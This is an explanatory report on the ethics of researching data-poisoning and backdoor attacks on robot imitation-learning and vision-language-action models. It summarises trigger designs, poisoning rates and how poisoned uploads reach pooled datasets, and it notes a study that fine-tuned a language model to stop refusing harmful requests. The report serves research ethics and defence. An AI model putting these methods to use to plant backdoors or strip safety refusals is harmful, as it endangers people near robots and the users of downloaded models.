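# Responsible disclosure and dual use in research on poisoning imitation-learning systems

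## Learning from demonstrations and how it can be poisoned

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy recorded demonstrations of that task or infer the aim behind them. Robot arms and some self-driving cars learn this way. Anyone who can slip bad demonstrations into the recordings can influence what the machine learns. Security researchers call this data poisoning, and they mostly study it by corrupting a dataset, training a system on it and watching what the system does. A paper that reveals a system's weak points can help both its builders and its attackers. Knowledge or tools that serve both protection and attack are called *dual use*. One way to manage this problem, which comes from software security, is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the researcher tells those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Many people still call it responsible disclosure.

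### An arm, a brick and four hundred recordings

An engineer could program a robot arm by hand to pick up a toy brick and set it on a black square, using a camera model and grip calculations, but the program would probably fail when the lighting changed. The alternative is to show the arm what to do. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, did this with a cheap hobbyist arm. An operator moved a second "leader" arm by hand, the working arm followed it, and a computer recorded everything. They collected 400 episodes of 15 seconds each, or 100 minutes of demonstration, with the brick in a random position each time, and kept 80 of the episodes for testing.

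Each episode is a long list that pairs what the cameras and joints registered at each instant with what the operator made the arm do next. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the task in the same terms. The learner receives a dataset of states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$ and tries to approximate the expert's *policy*, the rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. People use this approach when they can show the behaviour they want but would struggle to write it down as a reward. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) gives this as one of its first reasons for using imitation learning.

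Behavioural cloning is the simplest version. It is ordinary supervised learning from what the demonstrator saw to what the demonstrator did. Training looks for the settings $\theta$ of a neural network that make its actions differ as little as possible from the recorded ones, on average over all $N$ pairs:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(a_i, \pi_\theta(s_i)\big)$$

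where $L$ measures how far the network's action is from the recorded one. The known weakness is that small errors feed on themselves. Suppose the arm drifts a centimetre to the left of anywhere the operator ever took it. It has no example to go by there, so its next move is a bit worse, and that takes it further off. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, point out that an attacker can exploit this: one small push at the right moment, and the policy's own errors do the rest.

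Another family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes the demonstrator had a goal and tries to infer it. These methods work out a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, then train a policy to collect as much of that reward as possible. For the arm, the inferred reward might be high whenever the brick sits on the square. The arm could then find a route that the operator never showed, or cope with a different table. However, the recordings can fit more than one goal. The same 400 episodes fit both "brick on the square" and "gripper ends up above the square", and Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, note that many rewards can explain a single optimal policy. The method therefore needs an extra rule for choosing among them.

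Developers can also infer an objective from preferences. A person says which of two attempts was better, and the learner fits a reward that scores the better attempt higher. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) describes related work that uses ranks to revise the rewards of imperfect demonstrations. A *learned objective* is a goal or reward function that a system infers from demonstrations, preferences or feedback instead of one written by a designer. Corrupting an inferred reward could give an attacker much more influence than corrupting a behavioural cloner, which learns a bad movement for situations like the one in the bad demonstration. A demonstration that distorts an inferred reward can, in principle, change what the system pursues everywhere, including in situations that nobody demonstrated.

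Vision-language-action models are mostly a form of behavioural cloning. They are large neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The one in the brick example, smolVLA, receives an overhead image, an image from a wrist camera, the instruction as text and the current positions of six joints. It outputs a short sequence of future joint positions, which the arm carries out in order. Its developers first trained it on other people's recordings, and a user then adjusts it with a few hundred of their own. *LEROBOT* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the free software library behind much of this work, reports that developers increasingly use behavioural cloning to build general-purpose robot models that work across tasks and even robot bodies. The training recordings contain all the inputs and target actions, so an attacker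 who can edit the recordings can change any of them.

### What counts as poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. That vocabulary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It traces the first known case, which predates modern robot learning, to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms.

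Write $p$ for the *poisoning rate*, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. A behavioural cloner that trains on the mixture ends up minimising

$$(1-p)\,\bar L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + p\,\bar L_{\text{poisoned}}(\theta)$$

where each $\bar L$ is the average error on that part of the data. Nothing in the procedure marks the second term as hostile. The rate does need a denominator, though, and authors choose different ones. Bühler and Schutera count whole episodes. Kalra and colleagues count the frames that show one particular driving action, and 5% of those frames comes to 2.31% of their full dataset. Dasgupta keeps two numbers, one for the fraction of demonstrations that an adversary has altered and one for how much of each demonstration the adversary changed. A bare "one per cent" means little until the reader knows one per cent of what.

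Poisoning happens during training, whereas a *test-time attack* changes what the trained system perceives, for example by altering a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign. Earlier attacks on imitation learners were test-time attacks, and Kalra and colleagues observe that they assumed the attacker could inspect the trained policy's internals. A poisoning attack can work without that access.

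Honest mistakes are harder to tell from poisoning. *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025), a post by Hugging Face, which hosts a great deal of open robot data, lists problems its staff found in volunteers' uploads: empty instructions, instructions that read "task desc", camera labels that mean a side view in some datasets and a wrist view in others, and episodes one frame long. Presumably nobody meant any harm. Researchers differ on whether intent matters. Hussein and colleagues treat any demonstration that departs from the expert's optimal policy as adversarial, whatever the reason, while Dasgupta has in mind demonstrators who intend to make the system misbehave. The broad definition suits an engineer filtering out bad data, because the data don't record anyone's motives. For questions about publishing, the definition has to include intent, because an attacker might read the literature to find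 out which mistakes do the most damage, and a careless operator does not.

Software intrusion is also a separate matter, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity. An intruder could alter a dataset, but a poisoner may not need to break in. On an open platform, they can upload episodes like any other contributor, and the software can work exactly as intended.

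### General damage, backdoors and the threat model

Some attackers want to make the system perform worse in general, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In the running example, the arm would fumble bricks all day. The two halves of the sum above conflict in this attack, because the clean and poisoned recordings show different actions for the same situation. Crude versions of the attack may therefore need a large share of the data to outweigh the clean recordings. Victims also tend to notice the attack, because the damage shows up in ordinary performance tests.

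A *backdoor* gets around both difficulties. It is a poisoned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen cue, the *trigger*, appears in the system's input. If the clean recordings never contain the trigger, they never contradict the poisoned ones, and a big enough network can fit both. The arm then picks and places as usual in any test that doesn't include the trigger. However, the attacker has to act twice, once to get the poisoned data into the training set and again, perhaps months later, to get the trigger in front of the machine. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. (They also describe targeted poisoning, which changes the system's output on a few chosen cases.) In a "clean-label" backdoor, the attacker alters only what the camera recorded, not the demonstrator's actions, so an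 inspector who checks only the actions will find nothing wrong.

Which of these an attacker could pull off depends on who the attacker is. A *threat model* spells that out: what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Knowledge runs from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the data and the model, to "black-box", where they can do little more than feed the system inputs and look at the outputs. Kalra and colleagues write theirs out in full. Their attacker

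- wants a driving policy to fail when the trigger appears,
- has complete access to the training dataset,
- cannot touch or inspect the policy that someone later trains on it,
- can see the policy's outputs at test time, and can insert the trigger into the camera image a limited number of times.

Complete access to the dataset is a strong assumption. Someone who contributes one small dataset to a pool of thousands cannot edit other contributors' recordings or pick the most useful ones to alter. Results that assume complete access may still hold for this contributor, but researchers would have to test that. Bühler and Schutera consider an attacker closer to this contributor, who adds a few episodes and leaves the rest unchanged.

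### Why demonstrations are exposed

Developers can get text and pictures in bulk from the internet, but each recording of a robot at work takes a physical robot and somebody's time. An hour and forty minutes of demonstration covers only one brick, one table and one arm. A model that should work in any kitchen needs recordings from many rooms, with many objects and robots. Most laboratories can't supply all of these alone, so developers pool their recordings.

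The LeRobot library is the clearest case. It provides a common format for recordings, and one of the arms it supports costs about €225 in parts. Cadene and colleagues report that by September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had openly shared over 16,000 datasets in that format. Hugging Face invites students and curious people to record and upload more. When the company's platform passed a million datasets of all kinds in May 2026, robotics and reinforcement learning were the fastest-growing category, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026).

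Data in the pool is unevenly spread across robot types, which affects how easily it can be checked. Cadene and colleagues count 9,126 datasets and about 137,000 episodes for the two cheapest arms, or roughly 15 episodes per dataset. The Panda, an expensive arm that research laboratories favour, has only 588 datasets but some 927,000 episodes, or nearly 1,600 per dataset. These averages are rough because the library began tracking episode numbers only in October 2024. A host could plausibly vet a few hundred large collections from known laboratories, but vetting thousands of tiny uploads from strangers would be much harder.

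Pooling also separates contributors from the people affected by their data. Bühler and Schutera describe a LeRobot community collection of 481 datasets and 22,900 episodes, and note that developers use community data to train base models for general release. Someone who downloads a base model to train a robot arm to handle bricks inherits whatever the pool contained and may never look at any of the episodes.

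In May 2025 Hugging Face said it had started work on an automatic curation pipeline, and it published a checklist for contributors that covers lighting, frame rates, camera names and the wording of instructions. The checklist doesn't address malicious contributors, which is understandable given the quality problems in honest uploads, but the omission leaves room for deliberate poisoning.

### What a poisoning paper makes public

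A researcher who poisons demonstrations on purpose ends up with several things to publish, and they come apart.

The *finding* is the claim that a certain amount of corrupted data led to a particular failure, in a particular kind of system and under a particular threat model. The *method* is how the attacker constructs poisoned demonstrations to cause that failure, and what makes the system learn from them. *Artifacts* are whatever the researcher releases with the paper, such as code, poisoned data, trained models or recordings.

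In one paper, Bühler and Schutera report what a handful of episodes did to the arm, explain how they made those episodes, and tell readers where to find the code and data. Kalra and colleagues released code and videos with their paper. Researchers could also publish a finding with only an outline of the method, or the full method without code.

The benefits and risks of publication differ for the finding, the method and the artifacts. The finding alone gives a company that hosts datasets a reason to check where its uploads come from. An attacker who reads only the finding learns that the attack can work but still has to make it work. The method makes that easier and the artifacts may remove the remaining work, but both also let other researchers check the claim and test defences against the attack. I would not rely too heavily on the boundaries between the three, however.

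When an attack is simple, reporting the finding is harder to separate from describing the method. Kalra and colleagues stress that their attack takes only minimal edits to a dataset, and stating such a finding precisely describes a fair amount of the method.

Coordinated disclosure depends on having someone to notify. With pooled demonstrations, that could be the dataset's host, the base model's developer, or everyone who has downloaded the dataset or the model.

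Anyone who does this research must therefore answer three questions. Which concerns does a researcher resolve by running the attack only on their own data, models and machines? Could the published result guide an attack on systems that people use? What should the researcher publish, to whom, and when?

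## Running the attack only on one's own machines

In a *contained experiment*, researchers attack only data, models and machines that they control. Where the computer stood settles less than it seems to, because poisoned datasets can travel and so can the models that people train on them. It is more useful to ask four things:

- Whose data did the researchers alter?
- Whose model did they train on it?
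- Who could have got physically hurt?
- Did anything poisoned leave the laboratory afterwards?

An experiment that counts as contained on the day it ends may no longer be contained a year later if a student uploads the project folder to a public site.

| Type of study | Data | Model | Who could get hurt | What leaves the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | The researchers' own copy | Their own | Nobody | Nothing, unless they release it |
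| Their own robot arm | Their own recordings | Their own copy of a downloaded model | Anyone within reach of the arm | Nothing, unless they release it |
| Rented training service | Their own | A copy on the provider's computers | Nobody physically | A corrupted model, which sits with the provider until someone deletes it |
| Poisoned dataset on a public hub | Their own, until others merge it with theirs | Any model that anyone trains on it | Anyone near a robot that runs such a model | The poisoned dataset |

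Bühler and Schutera's brick experiment belongs in the second row. A cheap hobby arm is unlikely to injure anyone, but the same experiment on an industrial arm would need a fence and an emergency stop, since the aim is to make the machine do something unexpected. Retraining a copy of smolVLA does not change the original. How contained the experiment stays depends on what is in the released code and data and how clearly anything poisoned is labeled.

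The attack on a rented service is harder to classify, but "partly contained" seems about right. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) attacked Tinker, a commercial service that trains language models for its customers. They corrupted the reward signal rather than demonstrations, but someone could poison an imitation learner through such a service in much the same way. For as little as $20, they trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and they deleted the resulting model afterwards. They used public datasets and an openly available model, and they call the attack a controlled research experiment. However, the provider ran the training on its own machines, and their ethics statement doesn't mention asking its permission.

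An experiment can pass every test until its last step, when the researchers post their poisoned episodes on the public hub so that others can check the result. An honest label protects anyone who reads the dataset's page. But a developer who gathers hundreds of community datasets with a script may never open that page, and the episodes can end up in a pooled collection without the warning.

### The argument that nobody was harmed

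The usual defence of a contained experiment is "we ran it locally, so nobody was harmed". Written out, it needs five premises:

1. The researchers altered only their own data, or private copies of other people's.
2. They trained only their own models.
3. Nobody outside the team took part, knowingly or not, and nobody inside it got hurt.
4. Nothing poisoned left the laboratory.
5. An experiment can harm people only through what happens while the researchers run it and through what escapes from it.

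The first two are factual, and a reviewer can mostly check them. The third is easy to get wrong because researchers tend to think of a system's users and forget the people who maintain it or check contributions to it. The fourth is a claim about everything up to the present, so the researchers have to keep it true.

The fifth fails once there is a paper, because someone can read it and attack a system that the researchers never touched. Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, therefore ask who might be affected by the research process and, separately, by the publication of its results. They apply this to a paper from their own laboratory about a tool that finds flaws in the network software of small embedded devices. A team could run such a tool entirely on its own equipment, but Davis and colleagues still list the risk that adversaries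 will use it to find unknown flaws in other software.

The deleted model in the Tinker study shows the same split. Deleting it dealt with a harm from running the experiment, since nobody can now misuse that copy. But Huang and colleagues also released code for the attack, and a reader with the code and a small budget could probably train a replacement. The researchers acknowledge that their description may help malicious actors and argue that the defence they publish alongside it is worth the risk. They may be right, but deleting the model doesn't support that argument.

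A researcher deciding whether to publish an attack method needs to predict what will happen, and that prediction stays the same even if the attacker who uses the method, and not the researcher, is to blame for the attack.

So if its first four premises hold, the defence shows that outsiders bore no risk while the experiment ran. This matters because outsiders who bear no risk and do no work for the study have little to consent to. The defence doesn't show whether publishing the result will hurt anyone.

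### Hypocrite commits

The best-documented case of an uncontained experiment comes from ordinary software, specifically the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Anyone can email the kernel's maintainers a proposed change, called a patch, which they review before merging. Strangers can contribute to a community pool of robot recordings in a similar way.

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a contributor could slip a security flaw past the reviewers inside a small, plausible fix. They called such a patch a "hypocrite commit". They used two anonymous email accounts, and the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021) lists the five patches that went out from them:

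- Three contained planted bugs. Maintainers dropped one because somebody else's nearly identical patch had gone into the kernel and come out again in 2019. In the other two they missed the planted bug but objected to something else, and neither patch went in.
- One looked like a hypocrite commit to the researchers when they sent it. They later worked out that it was a correct fix, and let the maintainers merge it.
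- One was an honest fix that had nothing to do with the study. Wu had forgotten to switch back to his own email address.

The researchers' safety plan depended on knowing which of their patches were dangerous, and they had misjudged one out of four. The patch they got wrong happened to be a harmless one they had thought was dangerous, rather than the reverse.

Later that August, Wu wrote to the maintainers under his own name to ask how they dealt with malicious contributors. His opening message didn't mention that he had been sending test patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, answered that everyone makes mistakes and that he trusts people to be around to fix theirs. Creating a false identity for one experiment breaks that trust.

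The study became controversial in November, when Wu and Lu posted its abstract on Twitter. They responded in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020) that they had done the experiment safely. They said they waited for a maintainer to reply that a patch looked good, then immediately pointed out the bug and supplied a proper fix. They also said that no bad patch had reached any branch of Linux, so no Linux user would be affected.

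Wu and Lu seem to have been right about Linux users. But the fuller disclosure four months later doesn't match their description of the safeguard. According to the disclosure, the maintainers had raised problems with all three bad patches, and it mentions no planted bug that a maintainer approved and the researchers then withdrew. The defence also left out the maintainers who reviewed the patches, though Wu and Lu apologised to them further down the same document and admitted that the work had wasted their time.

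In April 2021 the maintainers received more poor patches from the same research group. Kroah-Hartman took them for a continuation of the experiment, banned the whole university from contributing, and said he would remove its earlier contributions. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," he wrote, in a message that GamingOnLinux's *Linux kernel dev bans University of Minnesota for sending malicious patches* (2021) reproduces. The computer science department suspended the line of research the same day, as Heimdahl and Terveen (2021) announced in *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*. The researchers apologised on 24 April and withdrew their paper two days later. In the withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu (2021) said they were withdrawing it because they had studied the kernel community without appropriate consent and approval.

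The maintainers re-reviewed the university's patches because nobody could be sure which were honest. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* puts the total at 435 changes, of which 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. More than 80 developers helped with the reviews and repairs, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. The three bad patches that prompted this work never entered the kernel. A laboratory that slipped one poisoned dataset into a robotics hub could expect similar suspicion of everything else it had uploaded, and its honest colleagues would be suspected too.

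The researchers don't deserve all the blame, though. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes the April patches as part of a separate project, superfluous and of poor quality but submitted in good faith. Machek (2021), a kernel developer, pointed out on the mailing list that the university had deceived nobody in 2021 and that the maintainers were still spreading inaccurate information about its patches in late April. He asked whether the maintainers owed the university an apology too. Cook (2021) accepted the researchers' apology on the same list.

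The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that accepted the paper, said the reviewers' scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member had briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. After the November complaints, the chairs sent the authors to their institutional review board, the university committee that oversees research on people, and the board decided that the study was not human-subjects research. The programme committee later concluded that the authors had given the board too little detail about the experiment, and that asking it after the fact had been a mistake anyway.

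### A model hub and some expired web addresses

PoisonGPT, from 2023, passes the first three of the four tests and fails the last. Mithril Security, a French start-up, edited a copy of GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to give a false answer about who first landed on the Moon. The model otherwise behaved almost normally. The company changed the finished model rather than its training data, so this was not strictly data poisoning, but someone who downloaded the model would face the same problem. Nobody else's data or model changed, and nobody was in physical danger. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under an account name one letter away from EleutherAI's, and wrote a blog post about it. Hugging Face later disabled the model's page.

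Mithril could have measured everything about the model's behaviour without uploading it. The upload did show that a stranger could put a doctored model on the hub under a misleading name. This made the warning more vivid, and Mithril also had a commercial interest in the warning, since it was developing a tool to certify where models come from. But when a hub takes down a page, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Mithril could have made most of the same case with a private page and a colleague playing the victim.

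In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues found a more careful way to show that an attack would work. Publishers distribute many large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone training on the images downloads them separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains that have lapsed, and anyone who buys such a domain controls what later downloaders receive from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2022 about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two well-known datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M.

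The researchers bought some of the lapsed domains, served no poisoned images from them, and logged the incoming requests, which showed that people were still downloading the datasets. Earlier laboratory work by Carlini and Terzis had found that poisoning about 0.01% of the training data could be enough to plant a backdoor in a model that learns from images and captions. Together, the two experiments showed that an attacker could gain access to the training data and use it to plant a backdoor, and no real downloader received poisoned data in the process.

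Carlini and colleagues didn't need to buy anything to study the attack on Wikipedia. Developers often train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, so an attacker could make a malicious edit just before a snapshot and leave volunteers no time to undo it. From snapshot timings and the record of past edits, they estimated that an attacker could poison about 6.5% of the articles this way. They made no malicious edits, and they told the maintainers of the affected datasets about the problem.

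The study was still not fully contained, because the domain logs recorded requests from people who hadn't agreed to take part. Logging their requests is a much smaller imposition than sending them corrupted images, but a reader told only that "no poison was served" could miss it.

### Would the platform have caught it?

The strongest reason to test an attack on a real platform is that a contained study can't show whether the platform would have stopped it. Researchers working on their own machines can show that a few bad episodes ruin a policy, but not that a dataset host would have accepted those episodes or that a developer would have kept them after filtering. Splitting the attack into parts, as Carlini and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve this, because a filter might still have removed the swapped images before training.

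In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers explained that they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for the patches. Anyone who wants to test the vigilance of a dataset host will face the same difficulty.

However, they learned very little from their live test. Three bad patches are far too few to estimate how often reviewers miss a planted bug, and all three failed to get in. The programme committee of IEEE S&P examined the patches and decided the experiments didn't convincingly support the paper's main claims. It also thought a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have had equal or greater scientific value with much less potential for harm.

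Evidence of what review can miss was available without deceiving anyone. Wu and Lu had also collected 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs. The 2019 patch that resembled one of theirs had got into the kernel before the maintainers reverted it, which makes it better evidence than anything the researchers submitted.

A researcher could do something similar with robotics data by counting how many of the defective episodes that Hugging Face found in volunteers' uploads made it into curated collections. This would measure how well the curators catch clumsy errors without anyone having to upload bad data, but it would be only weak evidence of how well they would catch a careful attacker.

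Live tests also tend to be harder to control than they look. In an open letter urging the conference to reconsider the paper, Linderud and Torres-Arias warned that automated systems may copy a bad kernel patch into other release channels and fail to copy the later fix. The planted bugs never spread this way, but pooled demonstrations have the same weakness, because deleting a bad dataset from its host doesn't remove it from collections that other people have already built.

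### Consent and the Menlo Report

The programme committee used the Menlo Report, the best-known ethical guide for computing research, to judge the Linux study. The Menlo Report, from 2012, adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to research on human subjects. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues trace the Menlo Report to a 2009 dispute among network researchers over whether they could ethically infiltrate botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The report's four principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest.

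Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, report that the US Department of Homeland Security has marked the Menlo Report as archived and has not offered a replacement. Security conferences still refer authors to it, and Huang and colleagues organised their 2026 ethics statement around its principles. Researchers can still use it as a checklist, but they shouldn't expect anyone to update it for pooled robot data.

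*Respect for persons* mostly means informed consent. The Menlo Report extends the concern to secondary stakeholders, people whom a study may affect even though they are not its direct subjects. The programme committee couldn't agree on whether the Linux maintainers were human subjects, but had no doubt that the study had violated the autonomy of secondary stakeholders. This extension matters for poisoning research because the people affected are often reviewers, dataset curators and downloaders whom nobody thinks of as participants.

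Under *beneficence*, researchers should weigh probable harm against probable benefit and build that weighing into their methods. A simulated platform is therefore preferable if it would answer the question nearly as well. In the extended version of their paper, Sri Ramulu and colleagues associate *justice* with fairness, equity and compensation. In a poisoning study, that means considering who would be harmed. Hobbyists who can't record enough data of their own depend most on community datasets, so a poisoned one would harm them most. The fourth principle covers, among other things, whether researchers are breaking a contract or a law when they attack a service they rent.

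Permission can make a live test acceptable. Companies already send staged phishing emails that only a few managers know are a test. A dataset host could agree to something similar. It would give one or two employees a list of the poisoned uploads and the power to block them. It would tell the other reviewers in advance that a test would happen sometime in the next few months, and explain it fully afterwards. This would address most of the Minnesota researchers' worry about forewarned reviewers, though probably not all of it, since people who expect a test may look a little harder and make the platform seem safer than it is.

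Testing an attack on someone else's system requires consent from someone with the authority to give it. By Kroah-Hartman's figures, about 4,000 people from more than 450 companies contribute to the Linux kernel each year, and no researcher could get consent from all of them. A senior maintainer could at least have approved the test and stopped bad patches from going in. A company that runs a hub is easier to ask. It can consent for its own staff and servers, but not for a hobbyist who downloads a collection during the test, so the poisoned uploads have to stay in a part of the system closed to the public. The researchers should also get a written promise that they may publish the result, because the host might not like it.

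Demonstrators' consent also matters, even when the whole experiment happens in one laboratory. This is barely an issue if the researchers record the bad demonstrations themselves. If they recruit students or volunteers, those people should know that they are helping to corrupt a robot's training, who will see the recordings, and whether the robot's arm could hit them while it learns.

Some studies may need to hide their purpose from volunteers, for example to find out whether an operator would notice that a requested movement was odd. The researchers then have to disclose what they withheld in a debriefing, and the lack of one was among the programme committee's complaints about the Linux study. The debriefing should come before the training run, because a volunteer who hears the truth may want to withdraw their recordings, and deleting a recording doesn't remove its influence from a model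 that has already trained on it.

Researchers can also poison recordings that volunteers made in good faith for someone else's project. An open licence may well permit this, and it seems to harm no one while the altered copy stays private. If the copy goes public, the contributor's name could be attached to sabotage they had no part in. The researchers can avoid that by removing the name or marking every episode they changed.

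## Whether a laboratory result carries over to systems in use

An *operational system* is one in real use by people who have not agreed to be part of an experiment. For a published poisoning attack to work against one, five things have to happen:

1. The attacker gets bad demonstrations into the data.
2. The operator, or whoever supplies the operator's model, trains on that data without filtering them out.
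3. The effect survives in a dataset much larger and more varied than the laboratory's, and survives any later training.
4. The attacker can bring the effect about while the system is in use, which for a backdoor means getting the trigger in front of it.
5. Harm follows.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole attack can be unlikely to succeed even if each step is likely to. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the attack would work about 17% of the time ($0.7^5$). These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the chances for a real robot. An attacker can look for an easy target and try more than once, so a low success rate against the typical robot would not make every robot safe.

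Most of the experiments below are contained, so they mainly test whether a model can learn a backdoor and provide little evidence about whether an outsider could insert one into somebody else's model.

### A simulated car and a real arm

Kalra and colleagues used Car Racing, a simulated driving game in which the policy sees a small image of the track and picks one of five actions, such as accelerating or turning left. The demonstrations came from a trained driving program rather than people. The researchers added a visual cue to 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31% of the dataset, and trained a behavioural cloning policy on the altered data.

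Averaged over ten training runs, the poisoned policy accelerated on 96% of the frames with the cue, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Poisoning barely changed the ordinary driving score, which went from 841 to 839. The score stayed roughly level until the researchers had altered more than 70% of the acceleration frames.

This result is good evidence that behavioural cloning can learn a backdoor from a small share of the data and that an ordinary driving test will not detect it. It provides little evidence about whether the attack would work on a real car, because the network was small and software put the cue in the same place in every image, so the policy never had to recognise it through rain or glare.

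Bühler and Schutera tested a brick-moving model on a real robot arm. They trained three versions of it on the same 320 clean episodes, adding zero, one or three poisoned episodes that linked a cue word in the instruction to a useless movement. Each version made 120 attempts, 30 with an ordinary instruction and 90 with the cue word, and had 30 seconds per attempt to move the brick onto the square.

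| Poisoned episodes added | Success with the cue word | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | about 50% |
| 1 | 6.7% | about 50% |
| 3 | 0% | about 50% |

The top row shows that a model trained without poisoned episodes also did worse when the cue word appeared, presumably because the word was odd. The effect of three poisoned episodes should therefore be measured as the fall from 27.8% to zero, not from 50%. The way the arm failed does suggest a real backdoor, though. With one poisoned episode, it still moved roughly towards the brick and missed, whereas with three it went to a fixed position and stayed there.

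The claim that poisoning did not affect ordinary behaviour rests on only 30 attempts per version of the model. If the true success rate is 50%, chance could easily produce a measured rate anywhere from about 32% to 68%, which is enough to hide a noticeable decline. The researchers also appear to have trained only one model at each level of poisoning, so another training run might give different results. They acknowledge that they tested only one task, one model, one robot, one cue word and one kind of sabotage.

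### Bigger models and more tasks

Three other studies from 2026 attack vision-language-action models. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the same type of cheap arm as Bühler and Schutera but tried five models and five tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg. They had 100 recordings of each task and poisoned 10% of the data. Their trigger was the arm's position at the start of the task.

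In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, a different team, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), had a harder goal than the Tinker study. They wanted the robot to carry out a different task, chosen by the attacker, whenever a certain object was in view. They tested this on four models in LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks, and then on a real arm.

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, built backdoors that the attacker can turn off with a second cue. They trained smolVLA on two public robot datasets and checked its predicted movements against recorded camera frames. They also show photographs of a physical arm misbehaving, but they scripted those movements by hand rather than having a poisoned model control the arm.

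| Study | Testbed | Poisoning rate | Result when the trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues | Simulated driving game | 2.31% of frames | Policy accelerated on 96% of frames |
| Bühler and Schutera | Real arm, one task, one model | 3 of 323 episodes | Success fell from 27.8% to 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Real arm, five tasks, five models | 10% | Robot failed 89.5% to 98.3% of the time |
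| Huang, Chen and colleagues | Simulation, four models | 1% of demonstrations | Robot completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | Real arm, four tasks, one model | 2 of 202 demonstrations per task | Robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials |
| Syeda and Elmahallawy | Recorded frames, one model | 20% of demonstrations | Prediction matched the sabotage on 63% to 71% of frames, for two of three attacks |

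The last column mixes results that differ in difficulty. Making a robot fail is relatively easy because robots often fail anyway. In the LIBERO tests, one unpoisoned model failed 32% of its tasks with the trigger object in view. Making a robot do something specific is much harder. In one group of tasks, an earlier attack made the robot fail 94% of the time but got it to complete the attacker's task only 36% of the time.

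Attacks also succeed less often on real hardware than in simulation. Guo and colleagues reran two earlier attacks that use visible objects as triggers. In three of the four groups of simulated tasks, these attacks made the robot fail 80% to 89% of the time. On the real arm, they made it fail 36% to 76% of the time. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in lighting, viewpoint and background. This seems plausible, although they were promoting a rival attack and had some interest in the older ones doing badly.

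Their own attack held up fairly well when Syeda and Elmahallawy reproduced it on their two datasets, with success rates of 86% and 74%, though at double the original poisoning rate and by a different measure of success. When they reproduced two other published attacks at the 2% rate given in the original papers, neither worked reliably. That attacks can fail to carry over between laboratories is a reason to be cautious about assuming they will work in a warehouse.

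The 1% figure in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* also needs a caveat, because the attacker in that study controls how the model trains as well as 1% of its training data. Someone who only uploads demonstrations has no control over how the model trains. At the same 1% rate, the best earlier attack, which mixed its poisoned demonstrations into ordinary training, completed the attacker's task only 15.5% of the time on average.

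However, most of the improvement may be possible without controlling the training. In one of their simulated settings, Huang, Chen and colleagues kept their optimised trigger object but trained the model in a more ordinary way, and the success rate fell only from 86.4% to 68.8%. They needed access to the model's internals to design that object, but the weights of several popular robot models are public. An uploader who guessed which model the victim would use might get much of the effect, though the paper doesn't test this.

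### Getting the data in and past the checks

The best measurements of how open the supply of robot training material is come from a neighbouring field. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, examined the 3D object models that developers load into robot simulators. In one simulator's public repository, outside contributors had supplied 2,268 of the 3,358 models, and users had downloaded those more than 4.29 million times. On general dataset hosts, the researchers found two accounts with no stated affiliation whose collections had 37,100 and 12,522 downloads. The platforms' review policies mainly covered malware, copyright and file formats, and none publicly described a check for the kind of tampering the researchers considered.

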